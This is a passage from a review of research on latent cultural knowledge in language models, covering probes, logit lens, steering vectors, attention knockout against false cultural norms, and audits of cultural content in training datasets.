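One of the paper's examples fits this reading. The question is what Chinese people should avoid during the Ghost Festival, when spirits are believed to roam. The original Qwen3-32B thought in English and mentioned that swimming might be risky if spirits were near water, but chose getting a haircut. The new version thought in Chinese and correctly chose swimming. The original model had already come up with the relevant idea but gave it too little weight.

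Ye and colleagues argue that larger models will still benefit from thinking in a culture's own language. They found that how often switching languages corrected an answer, compared with how often it made a correct one wrong, stayed fairly stable as models grew. But the overall gain was only 0.7 points for the 32B model on both cultural tests, and they did not test larger models.

Thinking in the local language can also make results worse. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that a model trained to think in Japanese did worse on tests of everyday morality and cultural bias, whether the tests were Japanese or translated from English. This suggests a general loss of social judgement. The training had covered mathematics, coding and logic, and the paper suggests that it may have made the model forget other things.

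Training for mathematics may not teach a model how best to search its memory. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, a prompt to think step by step raised one model's recall only slightly, by just over 1 point on two sets of factual questions, and lowered three models' mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, also improved recall, so better training might bring out more knowledge than current reasoning models show.

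### When reasoning has something to work with

To separate knowledge from its use, researchers need to check both on the same questions. *CultureForest* (2026) sets out a way to do this. Each of its questions depends on three cultural norms, and the researchers check which of them the model already knows. If *K* is the share it knows, then

*P*(correct) = Σ_k *P*(*K* = *k*) × *P*(correct | *K* = *k*)

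Reasoning mainly raises the last term, and mostly when *k* is high. In an invented example, two models each answer 60 percent of questions correctly when they know most of the norms and 35 percent when they don't. If reasoning raises the first figure to 90 percent and leaves the second unchanged, a model that knows most of the norms for 80 percent of the questions would improve from 55 to 79 percent overall, while one that knows them for only 20 percent would improve from 40 to 46 percent. As with recall failures, the possible gain depends on how much the model already knows.

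*CultureForest* also includes a condition that puts all three norms in the prompt, so differences between models depend more on how well they use the norms. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) similarly compared models with and without added cultural norms. Without them, a 14B Qwen model trained to reason did worse than an ordinary one, possibly because the extra training had erased some of its knowledge. Adding the norms improved the reasoning model significantly, and the paper concludes that reasoning models make better use of such norms.

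Reasoning is therefore most likely to help when a model knows a convention but does not connect it to the user, as happens with units in large models. If the model does not know the custom, it can still rule out unlikely options or infer an answer from neighbouring cultures, but it may also invent a custom and reach a wrong answer.

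## Reading cultural knowledge from a model's internal activations

If no prompt gets a model to name the Finnish smith god, its answers cannot show whether the name is in its parameters. Researchers can also examine an open model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for cultural information missing from its answers.

### How researchers read activations

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. For layer *l*, the update is

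*x*_*l* = *x*_(*l*−1) + *a*_*l* + *m*_*l*

where *a* is what the layer brings in from earlier tokens and *m* is what it computes from the token's own vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

A linear probe takes a vector *h* from some layer and computes *Wh* + *b*, which gives one score for each possible label. Researchers fit *W* and *b* on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), for example, probes accurately identified the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the single vector at the full stop. A successful probe shows that the vector contains the information in a simple form, but the model may not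 use that information when it answers.

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. It gives a rough idea of which token the model would predict at that depth. Training does not prepare the middle layers to be read this way, so the lens can miss information in them.

### Twenty-seven roles in ten mythologies

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) used these tools to find where models lose the names of less familiar gods. They took 27 roles from a standard index of folk-tale motifs and recorded who or what fills each one in Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian tradition. The smith of the gods, for example, is Hephaestus in Greek myth, Vulcan in Roman and Ilmarinen in Finnish.

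The researchers ran three tests on 18 open models with between 1.2 and 34 billion parameters:

- **Probe:** The model reads a sentence such as "Ilmarinen embodies the role of smith of the gods", and a probe uses the activations to pick one of the ten cultures.
- **Multiple choice:** The model reads the culture and the role, then picks from the ten names that fill that role in the different cultures.
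- **Free answer:** The model reads the culture and the role and has to produce the name. An entry counts as correct if at least three of five English wordings bring out the name.

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on the first two tests. As a second baseline, the researchers trained a classifier on only the spelling of the names, without any language model, and it picked the right culture 60 percent of the time. On average, the probe was right for 79 percent of the entries. The models picked the right name for 67 percent and produced it for 26 percent.

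Combining the probe with the free answers gives four possible outcomes for each entry.

| Probe | Free answer | Label in the paper | Percentage of entries, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserved | 5 to 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Decoding suppressed | 51 to 76 |
| Wrong | Right | Surface luck | 6 at most |
| Wrong | Wrong | Representationally flat | 10 to 33 |

In every model, the most common outcome was a correct probe and a wrong answer. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that models represent the cultural information but fail to turn it into the right name. They expect remedies that act on the output to help more than further pretraining on under-represented cultures. That result would strongly support the latency assumption, but one of the remedies they list is retrieval, which could supply the name even to a model that had never learned it.

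The table also implies fewer correct answers than the 26 percent average, because wrong answers make up 83 percent of its entries on average, leaving 17 percent correct. The split apparently uses stricter scoring, so the 65 percent average for "decoding suppressed" is probably several points too high.

### What the probe measures

The probe works from a sentence that already contains the name. When it labels Ilmarinen as Finnish, it shows that the model's activations distinguish Finnish names from others. To answer the free question, the model has to produce the name from the culture and the role. Someone can recognise Ilmarinen as a Finnish name without knowing who the Finnish smith god is, so a correct label from the probe does not mean that the model had the answer.

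The role doesn't affect the probe's result either. The probe uses activations averaged over the name only, and these models process text from left to right, so the words after the name cannot change those activations.

Much of the probe's score could come from spelling, since an ending such as "-inen" is typically Finnish. The spelling classifier scored 60 percent, compared with the probe's 79. The probe also scored about 53 percent on the vectors that enter the first layer, which are just the model's stored entries for each token. Later layers add about 25 points, and the probe beat the spelling classifier by a statistically significant margin in 17 of the 18 models. The models therefore hold information about these names beyond their spelling, though the probe's average margin over the classifier is only 19 points.

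Repeated names may raise the score further. Nearly a fifth of the entries share their name with another entry from the same culture. Loki, for example, appears in three Norse roles. Because the name comes first in the sentence, its activations are the same each time, so a probe trained on one Loki entry will easily recognise another. Chelombitko and colleagues don't mention keeping such entries together in either the training or the test data. The spelling classifier would benefit from the same repetition, so the difference between its score and the probe's is more informative than either score alone.

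The probe's score is also a poor guide to how much mythology a model knows. It was higher for Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, than for Gemma 4 31B (79 percent versus 69 percent), although Llama produced only 9 percent of the names and Gemma produced 43 percent, the most of any model.

Other probes come closer to testing the fact itself. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe that is given a question and a candidate answer and classifies the answer as right or wrong. This still tests recognition, but the probe has to connect the answer to the question. Gekhman and colleagues used the same candidate answers for their probe and the external scores, so the hidden knowledge they reported can't be explained simply by the probe being given an answer that the model had to produce.

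### Recognising a name and producing it

Multiple choice is a fairer comparison for the free answers, because the model gets the same culture and role in both. The average difference is still 41 percentage points. The two largest Gemma 4 models and both Qwen 3.6 models picked the right name for 93 to 96 percent of the entries in multiple choice, but gave it for only 35 to 43 percent in free answers. Five models scored higher on multiple choice than the probe did.

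Chelombitko and colleagues report that the gap between the probe and the free answers shrinks as models get larger but does not close in any family. The gap between multiple-choice and free answers grows with model size. The table gives percentages for the smallest and largest model in each family, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Family | Multiple choice | Free answer | Gap from probe to free answer | Gap from multiple choice to free answer |
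|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 20 → 74 | 9 → 25 | 70 → 63 | 11 → 49 |
| Gemma 4, E2B to 31B | 41 → 95 | 27 → 43 | 34 → 26 | 14 → 52 |
| Phi 4, 3.8B to 14B | 52 → 86 | 20 → 31 | 63 → 55 | 32 → 55 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 7B | 40 → 67 | 12 → 24 | 63 → 56 | 28 → 43 |
| Yi 1.5, 6B to 34B | 42 → 83 | 13 → 26 | 64 → 57 | 29 → 57 |

Some of this growth comes from the multiple-choice format, since the smallest Llama model rarely answered with an option letter. But as models got larger, they clearly improved much faster at recognising the names than at producing them. For Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues likewise found that models could recognise answers they could not produce.

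A model could score 95 percent on the multiple-choice questions without having learned that Ilmarinen is the Finnish smith god, because each option comes from a different culture and the model only has to pick the Finnish name. A harder version would list Ilmarinen with other Finnish figures, such as the thunder god Ukko.

The free questions are harder than they look because many of the roles do not identify a single name. The expected answer for the Norse supreme sky god is Thor, although Chelombitko and colleagues acknowledge that the chief sky god is Odin. The expected Norse magic weapon is the sword Gram, so a model that named Thor's hammer Mjölnir would be marked wrong. Models almost never produced the expected names for vague roles such as "repeated transformation". This vagueness matters little in multiple choice, where only one option is Norse. Part of the 41-point difference therefore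 comes from the questions rather than the models' recall.

### Where the name gets lost

Chelombitko and colleagues place the failure at the unembedding, the final conversion into words. Using the logit lens, they found that the first token of the correct name became the top prediction for 5 percent of the entries only in the last 12 percent of the layers. Swapping activations between questions about different cultures also had its largest effect near the last layers.

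These results show that models settle on a name late, which would be true whether or not they had stored the right one. In most models, the correct name did not rank first for even a quarter of the entries at any layer. If the models had usually found the name and then lost it in the final step, the lens would probably have detected it more often, though it can miss information. The probe can't show whether this happened, because it ran on sentences that contained the name and not on the questions. Nobody has shown that the activations contained "Ilmarinen" when a model failed to name the Finnish smith.

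The evidence that models fall back on better-known gods is also thin. When a model got all five wordings of a question wrong, its answers all began with the same word only 1.1 percent of the time, so it was not just repeating "Zeus". In multiple choice, 49 percent of the errors on Roman roles were the Greek counterpart, while about 11 percent would be expected if errors were random. But the answer key gives the Greek and Roman gods the same name for five of the 27 roles, including Apollo as sun god, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been the right name.

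### Asking again in another language

The models' answers under different wordings are better evidence of latent knowledge than the probe. Chelombitko and colleagues also asked each question five times in a modern language linked to the tradition, such as Finnish, Italian for Roman myth or Arabic for Egyptian myth. The models did slightly better in English overall, at 23 percent against 19. English led by 24 points for Greek myth and 18 for Egyptian, while Finnish and Chinese prompts beat English by 6 and 7 points. Those last two leads are barely above the noise, since the results for Mesopotamian myth differed by 4 points even though both sets of questions were in English.

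Failures also clustered by language. The results of two wordings correlated at 0.57 within a language and 0.29 across languages. Chelombitko and colleagues take this as evidence that the language of the prompt affects which names a model can retrieve. They argue that a poor command of the language cannot explain the result because it would make all the wordings in that language fail together, but that would raise the correlation within a language. A mistranslated role would have the same effect, and native speakers have not reviewed seven of the nine translated sets.

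But poor language skills cannot explain why a model gives a name in Finnish that it failed to give in English. The researchers had ten English wordings for 12 of the models, so they could compare asking ten questions in English with asking five in each of two languages. The table gives the percentage of names recovered under three standards.

| Standard | Ten English wordings | Five English and five local |
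|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten correct | 45 | 50 |
| At least three correct in either set of five | 23 | 28 |
| At least six of the ten correct | 17 | 13 |

Using two languages recovered more names, but less consistently. The models produced about half of the names at least once, roughly twice as many as they produced reliably. A proper name is hard to guess, so most of these names are probably in the parameters. The scoring may inflate the figure a little because it accepts the expected name anywhere in a reply, so a short name such as "Ra" could match by accident. Producing the names is still a more direct sign of latent knowledge than the probe provides. The other half of the names may be missing from the parameters, or the questions may have been too vague to elicit them.

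### What a model associates with its own answer

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, took a different approach and examined the activations behind answers that the models produced themselves. Their method, CultureScope, has three steps:

1. The model answers an open question, such as where Greeks most like to go on holiday within Greece. In the paper's example, it says Zakynthos.
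2. The researchers add together the activations for the nouns and verbs in the answer and insert the result into a new prompt, which makes the model list associated words. For Zakynthos, these included Santorini and Crete, but also Turkey and Istanbul.
3. A separate language model removes the words that have little to do with the question.

The model puts its own activations into words, so the researchers do not have to choose labels in advance, as they would for a probe. They used the method on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with everyday questions from the BLEnD test about 14 countries and regions.

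To measure how far a model mixes cultures, they first scored how distinctive each word is for a culture. If *g* is how often the word came up for that culture and *E* is how often it would come up if words were spread evenly, the score is

χ = max(0, *g* − *E*)² / *E*

Suppose "mahjong" is expected to come up twice for China but comes up 12 times. Its score for China is (12 − 2)² / 2 = 50. If the word also comes up more often than expected for South Korea, those 50 points are added to the flattening score from China to South Korea, which is the total for all such words.

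The strongest links were often between neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, for which the models generated few words, had only weak links. Yu and colleagues think this is because the models hold too little distinctive knowledge of these cultures to confuse it with anything else, not because they treat them fairly. They recommend giving models more such knowledge, as the data claim would suggest.

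The score can't confirm that reading, though it is plausible. The score is a sum, so a culture with fewer words will tend to score lower whatever the cause. The method also starts from the model's answer, so it can't find a stored fact that the answer did not draw on. A short list of words may therefore reflect failed recall or missing knowledge.

A multiple-choice test gives some further support. Its wrong options were the right answers for other cultures, so a question about a popular family game in China might offer the Korean game yutnori or Monopoly. With four options per question, the models averaged 38 to 44 percent overall, and 31 to 40 percent for the cultures whose languages have the fewest resources. Yu and colleagues report that errors about these cultures were not significantly skewed toward answers from well-documented ones. But one of the three models did show such a skew,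 and the smaller number of questions made an effect harder to detect, so the lower accuracy is firmer evidence than the apparent lack of bias.

One check in the same study favours the latency assumption. When the researchers added a model's associated words to the prompt, its accuracy on BLEnD's open questions rose by 2 to 6 points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, improved from 48.5 to 54.6 percent. This counts as elicitation because the words came from the model's own activations, but many errors remained.

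### Gods and everyday habits

The two studies can both be right, though one finds that a model's activations distinguish cultures even when its answers are wrong, and the other finds overlapping cultures and limited knowledge. A model's activations may mark an answer as Korean and still contain many Chinese associations. Chelombitko and colleagues think both problems can occur in the same model.

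The subject matter probably explains more of the difference. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions whose wrong options came from other cultures. The table gives the models' percentage scores, with scores corrected for guessing in brackets.

| Model | Mythological names | Everyday habits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 (71) | 43 (24) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 (63) | 44 (25) |

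The models recognised far more of the mythological names. Spelling probably helped, since "Ilmarinen" looks Finnish while the word "chess" does not point to any country. Gods also appear in encyclopaedias and retellings, whereas few people write down which game families in Assam usually play. Chelombitko and colleagues conjecture that their result will hold in other areas if the pretraining text contains the knowledge. The two sides disagree about whether that text contains knowledge of everyday habits in less documented cultures.

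## Changing a model's internal activations while it answers

A probe can find information in a model's activations that does not influence the model's answer. To test for influence, researchers change the activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

Arif and colleagues studied Qwen-3.5-27B's answers to prompts that included a false statement about a country's customs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active for 89 percent of the answers in which Qwen gave the right advice despite the false statement, and for 37 percent of the others. But switching on a feature of this kind while Qwen wrote its answers had little effect. The share of right advice rose from 46.2 to 49.5 percent, which could be chance.

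### Copying activations from one prompt to another

In activation patching, researchers save a model's activations on one prompt and insert some of them while the model processes another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so if activations from the second make the model complete the first with "Paris", they must carry information about the landmark. This shows that the activations are enough to change the answer, but not whether the model always needs them or what happens with other prompts.

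Veselovsky and colleagues used patching to find where Gemma 2 9B adapts its answers to a culture. In their example, an English question offers (1) George and (2) Sergey as a common name, and the model picks George. The researchers took the activations from the last token of the same question in Russian, with the options relabelled A and B, and inserted them while the model processed the English question. If the model then answers "B", the activations have only carried over the answer from the Russian prompt. If it answers "2", they have shifted the model towards the Russian option in the English question.

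When the researchers patched a layer between about the 23rd and the 30th of the model's 42, answers like "2" became more likely. Patching earlier layers had little effect, and patching later ones mostly made the model repeat the letter from the Russian question. Patching the same middle layers also had an effect, and a stronger one, when both prompts were in the local language and only one of them named a country. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that the model adapts in the same way whether a prompt states the culture or only implies it through the language.

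The Russian question was a plain translation, so its options apparently came in the same order as the English ones. A vector that encoded "the second option" would then have had the same effect as one that encoded "the Russian option".

### Adding a vector for a culture

Steering does not depend on any single pair of prompts. Researchers average the activations over many prompts that show some property and over many that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

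*v* = mean of *h*(*x*) over prompts with the property − mean of *h*(*x*) over prompts without it

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's activation at the last token of prompt *x* in a chosen layer. While the model writes its answer, the researchers add the steering vector *v* to its activations with a strength α:

*h*_new = *h* + α*v*

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for prompts that say "I live in Turkey" and (3, 2) for the same prompts without that sentence. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, 0). The subtraction cancels out whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as being questions.

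Veselovsky and colleagues built such vectors for their five countries and added them at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. Steering worked best when that layer was between about 19 and 28. The table gives the percentage of local answers, with unsteered prompts in the first and last columns.

| Test set | Country not stated | Vector from English prompts | Vector from local-language prompts | Vector from name questions only | Country stated |
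|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 68.5 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Names | 60.7 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 90.9 |
| Written by o1-preview | 55.7 | 62.4 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

The vector from English prompts produced 29 to 45 percent of the gain from stating the country. It also worked on questions in other languages.

The vector from name questions is the best evidence for latent knowledge. It cannot contain facts about food or drink, yet it raised the share of local answers on the o1-preview questions by almost 8 points. If the model picks rakı over whiskey after this change, it must already have linked rakı with Turkey. But on CulturalBench, no vector added more than about 3 points. Veselovsky and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best, apparently on the same questions, so gains that small may be partly luck.

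A weak result does not prove that the knowledge is absent either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that an average represents the individual prompts well when the two sets of activations form distinct clusters. If naming France changes the activations differently from question to question, the average will represent none of them well.

### Towards Turkey or away from America?

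A vector could raise these scores just by making the model avoid the American option, so Veselovsky and colleagues repeated the steering test with the five-option version of their questions. They also tried a "universal" vector for each country, made by averaging the vectors for the other cultures.

| Percentage of local answers | Country not stated | Own vector | Universal vector | Country stated |
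|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 41.8 | 71.9 | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| France | 23.3 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 86.0 |
| Russia | 28.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 91.4 |
| Turkey | 28.5 | 52.6 | 44.1 | 84.1 |
| United States | 21.9 | 59.6 | 37.1 | 84.8 |

A model that avoided the American option and guessed among the other four would be right 25 percent of the time. With the vectors for Bangladesh, Russia and Turkey, the model was right more than twice as often, so these vectors did more than steer it away from the American option. With the French vector, it was right only slightly more than 25 percent of the time.

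The universal vector for Turkey was built without the Turkish prompts, but it still raised the share of Turkish answers by almost 16 points. The model must have inferred the country from the language of the question, so the vector seems to make the model rely more on local context in general. But part of the vector probably points away from America, because in the two-option test, the best setting for the United States was to subtract the universal vector instead of adding it.

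Steering also changed the model's stories and other open-ended replies. In every language except French, GPT-4o rated the steered texts less stereotyped than texts from prompts that named the country. It also rated them more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Most of these differences are small compared with the margins of error. The clearest are in English, where the stereotype score fell from 0.40 to 0.16, and in Bengali, where the faithfulness score rose from 0.18 to 0.46.

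Some of the published samples described a dance from the wrong country. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance and added the Turkish vector, the model described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. With the Bangladeshi vector, it chose Bharatanatyam, which comes from Tamil Nadu in India. With the French and Russian vectors, it chose dances that matched the countries, the cancan and the khorovod. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a vector can represent a region more than a specific country. The model may also associate Bangladesh only weakly with Bangladeshi dances.

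### Steering with cultural features

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* tests whether failures come from missing knowledge or poor elicitation. The researchers ran about 200 statements about each of 22 countries through a model and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best distinguished the countries. For each country, they built a vector from the difference between its average features and those of the other countries.

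Two AI judges then compared steered texts, whose prompts named no country, with unsteered texts, whose prompts named one. For Gemma 2 9B, the steered text won 48 percent of the comparisons on faithfulness and lost 24 percent. It won 53 percent and lost 17 percent on how rare the cultural details were. The paper concludes that models don't necessarily lack knowledge of less common customs, though this varies by culture. Steering towards Thailand won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 3, while steering towards Egypt won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt for the steered text also named Egypt, the steered text won 13 and lost 5.

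The method for choosing the steering strength probably inflated these results. For each country, the researchers chose the lowest strength at which the steered texts scored better than texts from prompts naming the country. If they used the same prompts for the final comparison, this choice guaranteed some of the steered texts' wins. The vectors may also supply some of the cultural content. The researchers built them from statements about actual customs, and GPT-4.1 wrote about half of these statements, with instructions to include rarer customs. A vector built from "I live in Turkey", by contrast, contains no customs. The study included only countries with at least 500 statements in its source data, so it provides little evidence about poorly documented cultures.

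Other methods build the vector differently. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds vectors from opposite choices in the same dilemma, without naming any country. *YaPO* (2026) learns its vectors through training instead of averaging. A learned vector can absorb information from its training examples, so the improvement it produces is weaker evidence of what the model already knew. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found, like Veselovsky and colleagues, that cultural steering works best in deeper layers.

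### When the prompt contains a false custom

A model may also know a custom but give the wrong advice because the prompt contradicts it. Arif and colleagues built the CultureLens benchmark to study this. They used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to extract norms from the Cultural Atlas and to write a scenario, a true norm, a false norm and two possible answers for each. For 3,495 of the 9,261 scenarios, they also had it write a value behind the norm. For example, in a scenario about giving feedback in Thailand, the norm is that people avoid criticising others directly, and the value is avoiding harm or offence.

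The three models answered each scenario with up to eight combinations of evidence, once by choosing between the two answers and once freely. Two AI judges marked the free answers. They agreed with human annotators about 86 percent of the time and were usually stricter when they disagreed. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the documented norm, as a range across the three models.

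| Prompt contains | Two options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 70–78 | 40–52 |
| Country | 76–87 | 58–75 |
| Value | 82–94 | 61–75 |
| True norm | 86–98 | 76–82 |
| Country and value | 85–96 | 76–89 |
| Country and true norm | 93–98 | 93–96 |
| Country, value and true norm | 95–100 | 92–98 |
| Country and false norm | 29–44 | 16–43 |

Models followed a true norm more often when the prompt also named the country. When told that people point with their chin, with no country named, Gemma called it a "trick question", but it accepted the same statement about Samoa. Naming the country also made false norms more convincing, lowering Llama's share of right answers from 28 to 18 percent and Gemma's from 26 to 17, with almost no difference for Qwen. When the prompt only named Sweden, Llama said that declining a second helping is polite there, but it said this is impolite once the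 prompt contained the false norm.

How the prompt presented the false norm mattered even more. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the models answered correctly only 5 to 8 percent of the time. When the user added a sentence doubting the norm, Llama answered correctly 43 percent of the time, Gemma 60 percent and Qwen 91 percent.

### Blocking the false norm

Models bring in information from earlier tokens through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. In attention knockout, researchers set some of these weights to zero. Arif and colleagues did this for every token *t* after the user's message and every token *s* in the false norm:

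weight(*t* → *s*) = 0

One intervention leaves the norm in the prompt but blocks the model from reading it directly while writing the answer. In 400 scenarios, this raised Llama's share of right answers from 18.0 to 58.0 percent and Gemma's from 14.2 to 66.5 percent. When the prompt contained the country and no norm, the shares were 58.8 percent for Llama and 68.0 percent for Gemma. Blocking an equally long piece of the scenario instead did not help.

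Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers replaced its activations for the false norm with average activations from the scenario text. In 200 scenarios, this raised Qwen's share from 47.0 to 76.5 percent, close to the roughly 75 percent it reached when given only the country.

The norm affected the models' answers mainly through a few middle layers. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32 produced 73 percent of the full effect, and blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 of Gemma's 48 produced 86 percent. True norms took effect at the same depth as false ones, which suggests that the models do little to check a norm before using it.

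Arif and colleagues then split the scenarios into those a model had answered correctly when given only the country and those it had not. The table gives the percentage of right answers when the prompt contained a false norm. "Removed" means blocked in every layer for Llama and Gemma, and replaced for Qwen.

| Answer from the country alone | False norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
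| Right | Readable | 25.5 | 17.6 | 53.3 |
| Right | Removed | 88.9 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| Wrong | Readable | 7.3 | 7.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong | Removed | 13.9 | 25.8 | 22.9 |

In the scenarios a model had answered correctly, the false norm overrode knowledge that was still available. This is not very surprising. Answering a question does not change a model's parameters, so the false norm could not have erased the model's knowledge of the custom. A model that cannot read the norm also has almost the same information as one whose prompt names only the country.

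The experiment does show that the false norm had little effect on the rest of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) warns that information can pass between tokens before the layer where researchers block it. Here, information about the norm could still have reached later words in the user's message and been passed on from there. But the results closely match those for the country alone, which suggests that little information spread this way.

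The table also shows how unreliable a single answer is. With the norm removed, Llama and Gemma failed 11 to 14 percent of the questions they had previously got right and correctly answered 14 to 26 percent of those they had got wrong. Arif and colleagues accept that a model that answers wrongly when given only the country doesn't always lack the knowledge.

### Training models to reject false norms

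The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries and held out eight others, including Egypt, India and Japan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the answers used for training. They trained one version only on prompts that named the country. They trained the other on those prompts plus prompts with values, true norms and false norms, with answers that corrected the false norms. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the eight held-out countries before training, after the country-only training and after the fuller training.

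| Prompt contains | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 60.2 → 67.0 → 68.2 | 62.5 → 70.5 → 70.4 | 73.7 → 77.3 → 74.4 |
| Country and true norm | 91.5 → 99.5 → 85.5 | 93.8 → 99.8 → 86.9 | 95.3 → 100.0 → 88.8 |
| Country and false norm | 17.1 → 6.3 → 85.9 | 15.7 → 4.1 → 87.8 | 47.3 → 18.3 → 93.4 |

The country-only version made the models even more likely to accept a false norm. The fuller version largely solved that problem, with scores of 85 to 93 percent across the 67 training countries and the eight held-out ones, but the models then followed true norms less often. They also became worse at respecting personal wishes, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on against local custom. Llama's rate of advising guests to follow such requests fell from 75 to 26 percent. Adding examples of genuine requests to the training raised that rate to 100 percent, but it lowered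 Llama's score on false norms by about 3 points when the prompt named the country and by about 14 when it did not.

After the fuller training, the models scored 17 to 19 points higher when given a false norm than when given only the country, so they can't have got all of those answers from what they could recall about the country. A false norm shows which behaviour the question is about, and the right answer is usually the opposite, so a model that can identify the norm as false can reverse it. This may also be why the untrained Qwen reached 91 percent when the user expressed doubt, well above its score when given only the country.

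Recognising a false norm did not require much knowledge of the country either. When the prompt didn't name the country, the trained Llama was right 80 percent of the time, whether the norm was true or false. It may have judged by general plausibility or differences in wording. The high scores therefore show that models can learn to question a claim, but they are a poor measure of how many customs the models know.

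The smaller gains from country-only training are just as hard to interpret, because much of the improvement seems to be a general shift towards the kind of advice found in the Cultural Atlas. The training raised scores for the eight held-out countries by 4 to 8 points although it contained nothing about them, which suggests elicitation. But Llama's score also rose from 43 to 65 percent when the prompt named no country. Naming the country added about 16 points before the training and only about 4 afterwards.

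### What the remaining gap could contain

The untrained models scored 21 to 34 points higher when the prompt gave the true norm as well as the country than when it gave only the country. Neither prompt contained a false norm, so blocking false norms can't explain the gain. The models may not have known the norms, or may have known them but failed to recall them, and the study does not show which.

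Some of the gap may not reflect a lack of knowledge. When models were told only the country, between 9 and 18 percent of their answers were partly right. In a sample of 60 of these, 36 gave accurate advice about the country but left out the behaviour in question, and only 8 recommended something different. For example, when asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths and museums but did not mention family, which was the documented norm.

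When the prompt added the relevant value, Gemma put visiting family first. In the scenarios that had a value, adding it to a prompt that named the country closed between 38 and 55 percent of the gap to answers from prompts that also gave the true norm. This improvement could come from recall, since the value doesn't state the custom. But if the prompt says that avoiding offence is important, a model could infer that feedback should be indirect without any knowledge of Thailand.

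Arif and colleagues conclude that the models are still limited by what they know of each country's norms, because no fine-tuned model reached 79 percent when given only the country. But the scores could also have stayed below 79 percent if the models knew the norms and the training had not improved their recall. Asking the models directly about the customs they missed, as He and colleagues did with taboos, would help show which explanation is right.

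## What the training data contain and what models reproduce from them

When developers release a model's training text, researchers can measure how much cultural material it contains, or trace the model's answers to the documents it probably learned them from.

### The *Culture Funnel* audit

Sahu and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, support the data claim with an audit of ten public datasets. They had Cohere's Command-A model label 5.6 million texts by culture, subject, task and place, and used a separate program to identify the language. The culture labels follow AlKhamissi and colleagues' four categories, plus "general culture" for looser references. In the examples the researchers gave Command-A, asking for a suitable wedding gift in Egypt counts as "culture as dynamics", adding up the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees counts as "general culture",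 and asking for information about Mount Everest does not count as cultural.

| Dataset | Use | Texts labelled | With cultural content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | Instruction training | 1,510,000 | 12.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Preference alignment | 61,900 | 17.9 |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8 |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction training, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68.0 |
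| PRISM | Preference alignment, written by a multilingual community | 8,010 | 50.3 |
| ShareLM | Users' conversations with AI models | 2,910,000 | 23.9 |

The cultural share of the data falls between pretraining and reasoning training, but not steadily. UltraFeedback, an alignment dataset, has a higher share than Dolci, an instruction dataset, although developers usually use alignment data later and the paper's text says that they contain less culture. That statement is more accurate within subjects. In the arts and humanities, for example, 49 percent of Dolci's prompts are cultural, compared with 36 percent of UltraFeedback's. UltraFeedback's overall share is higher because mathematics makes up only 4 percent of it, compared with 42 percent of Dolci. The researchers also left out Dolci's programming and tool-use sections, so its true share is probably below 12 percent.

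The Aya Dataset and PRISM show that post-training data can be rich in cultural content. Only 12 percent of the prompts in the Dolci sample are cultural, but it still contains about 182,000 of them, twice as many as the Aya sample.

### How much of the fall is real?

Much of the fall in cultural share comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics, which rarely refers to culture, makes up 89 percent of OpenThoughts. If each subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, Dolci's overall share would be about 35 percent. The change in subjects therefore accounts for about 30 of the 53 percentage points between the two datasets. The other 23 come from lower shares within subjects, but this part of the estimate is less reliable.

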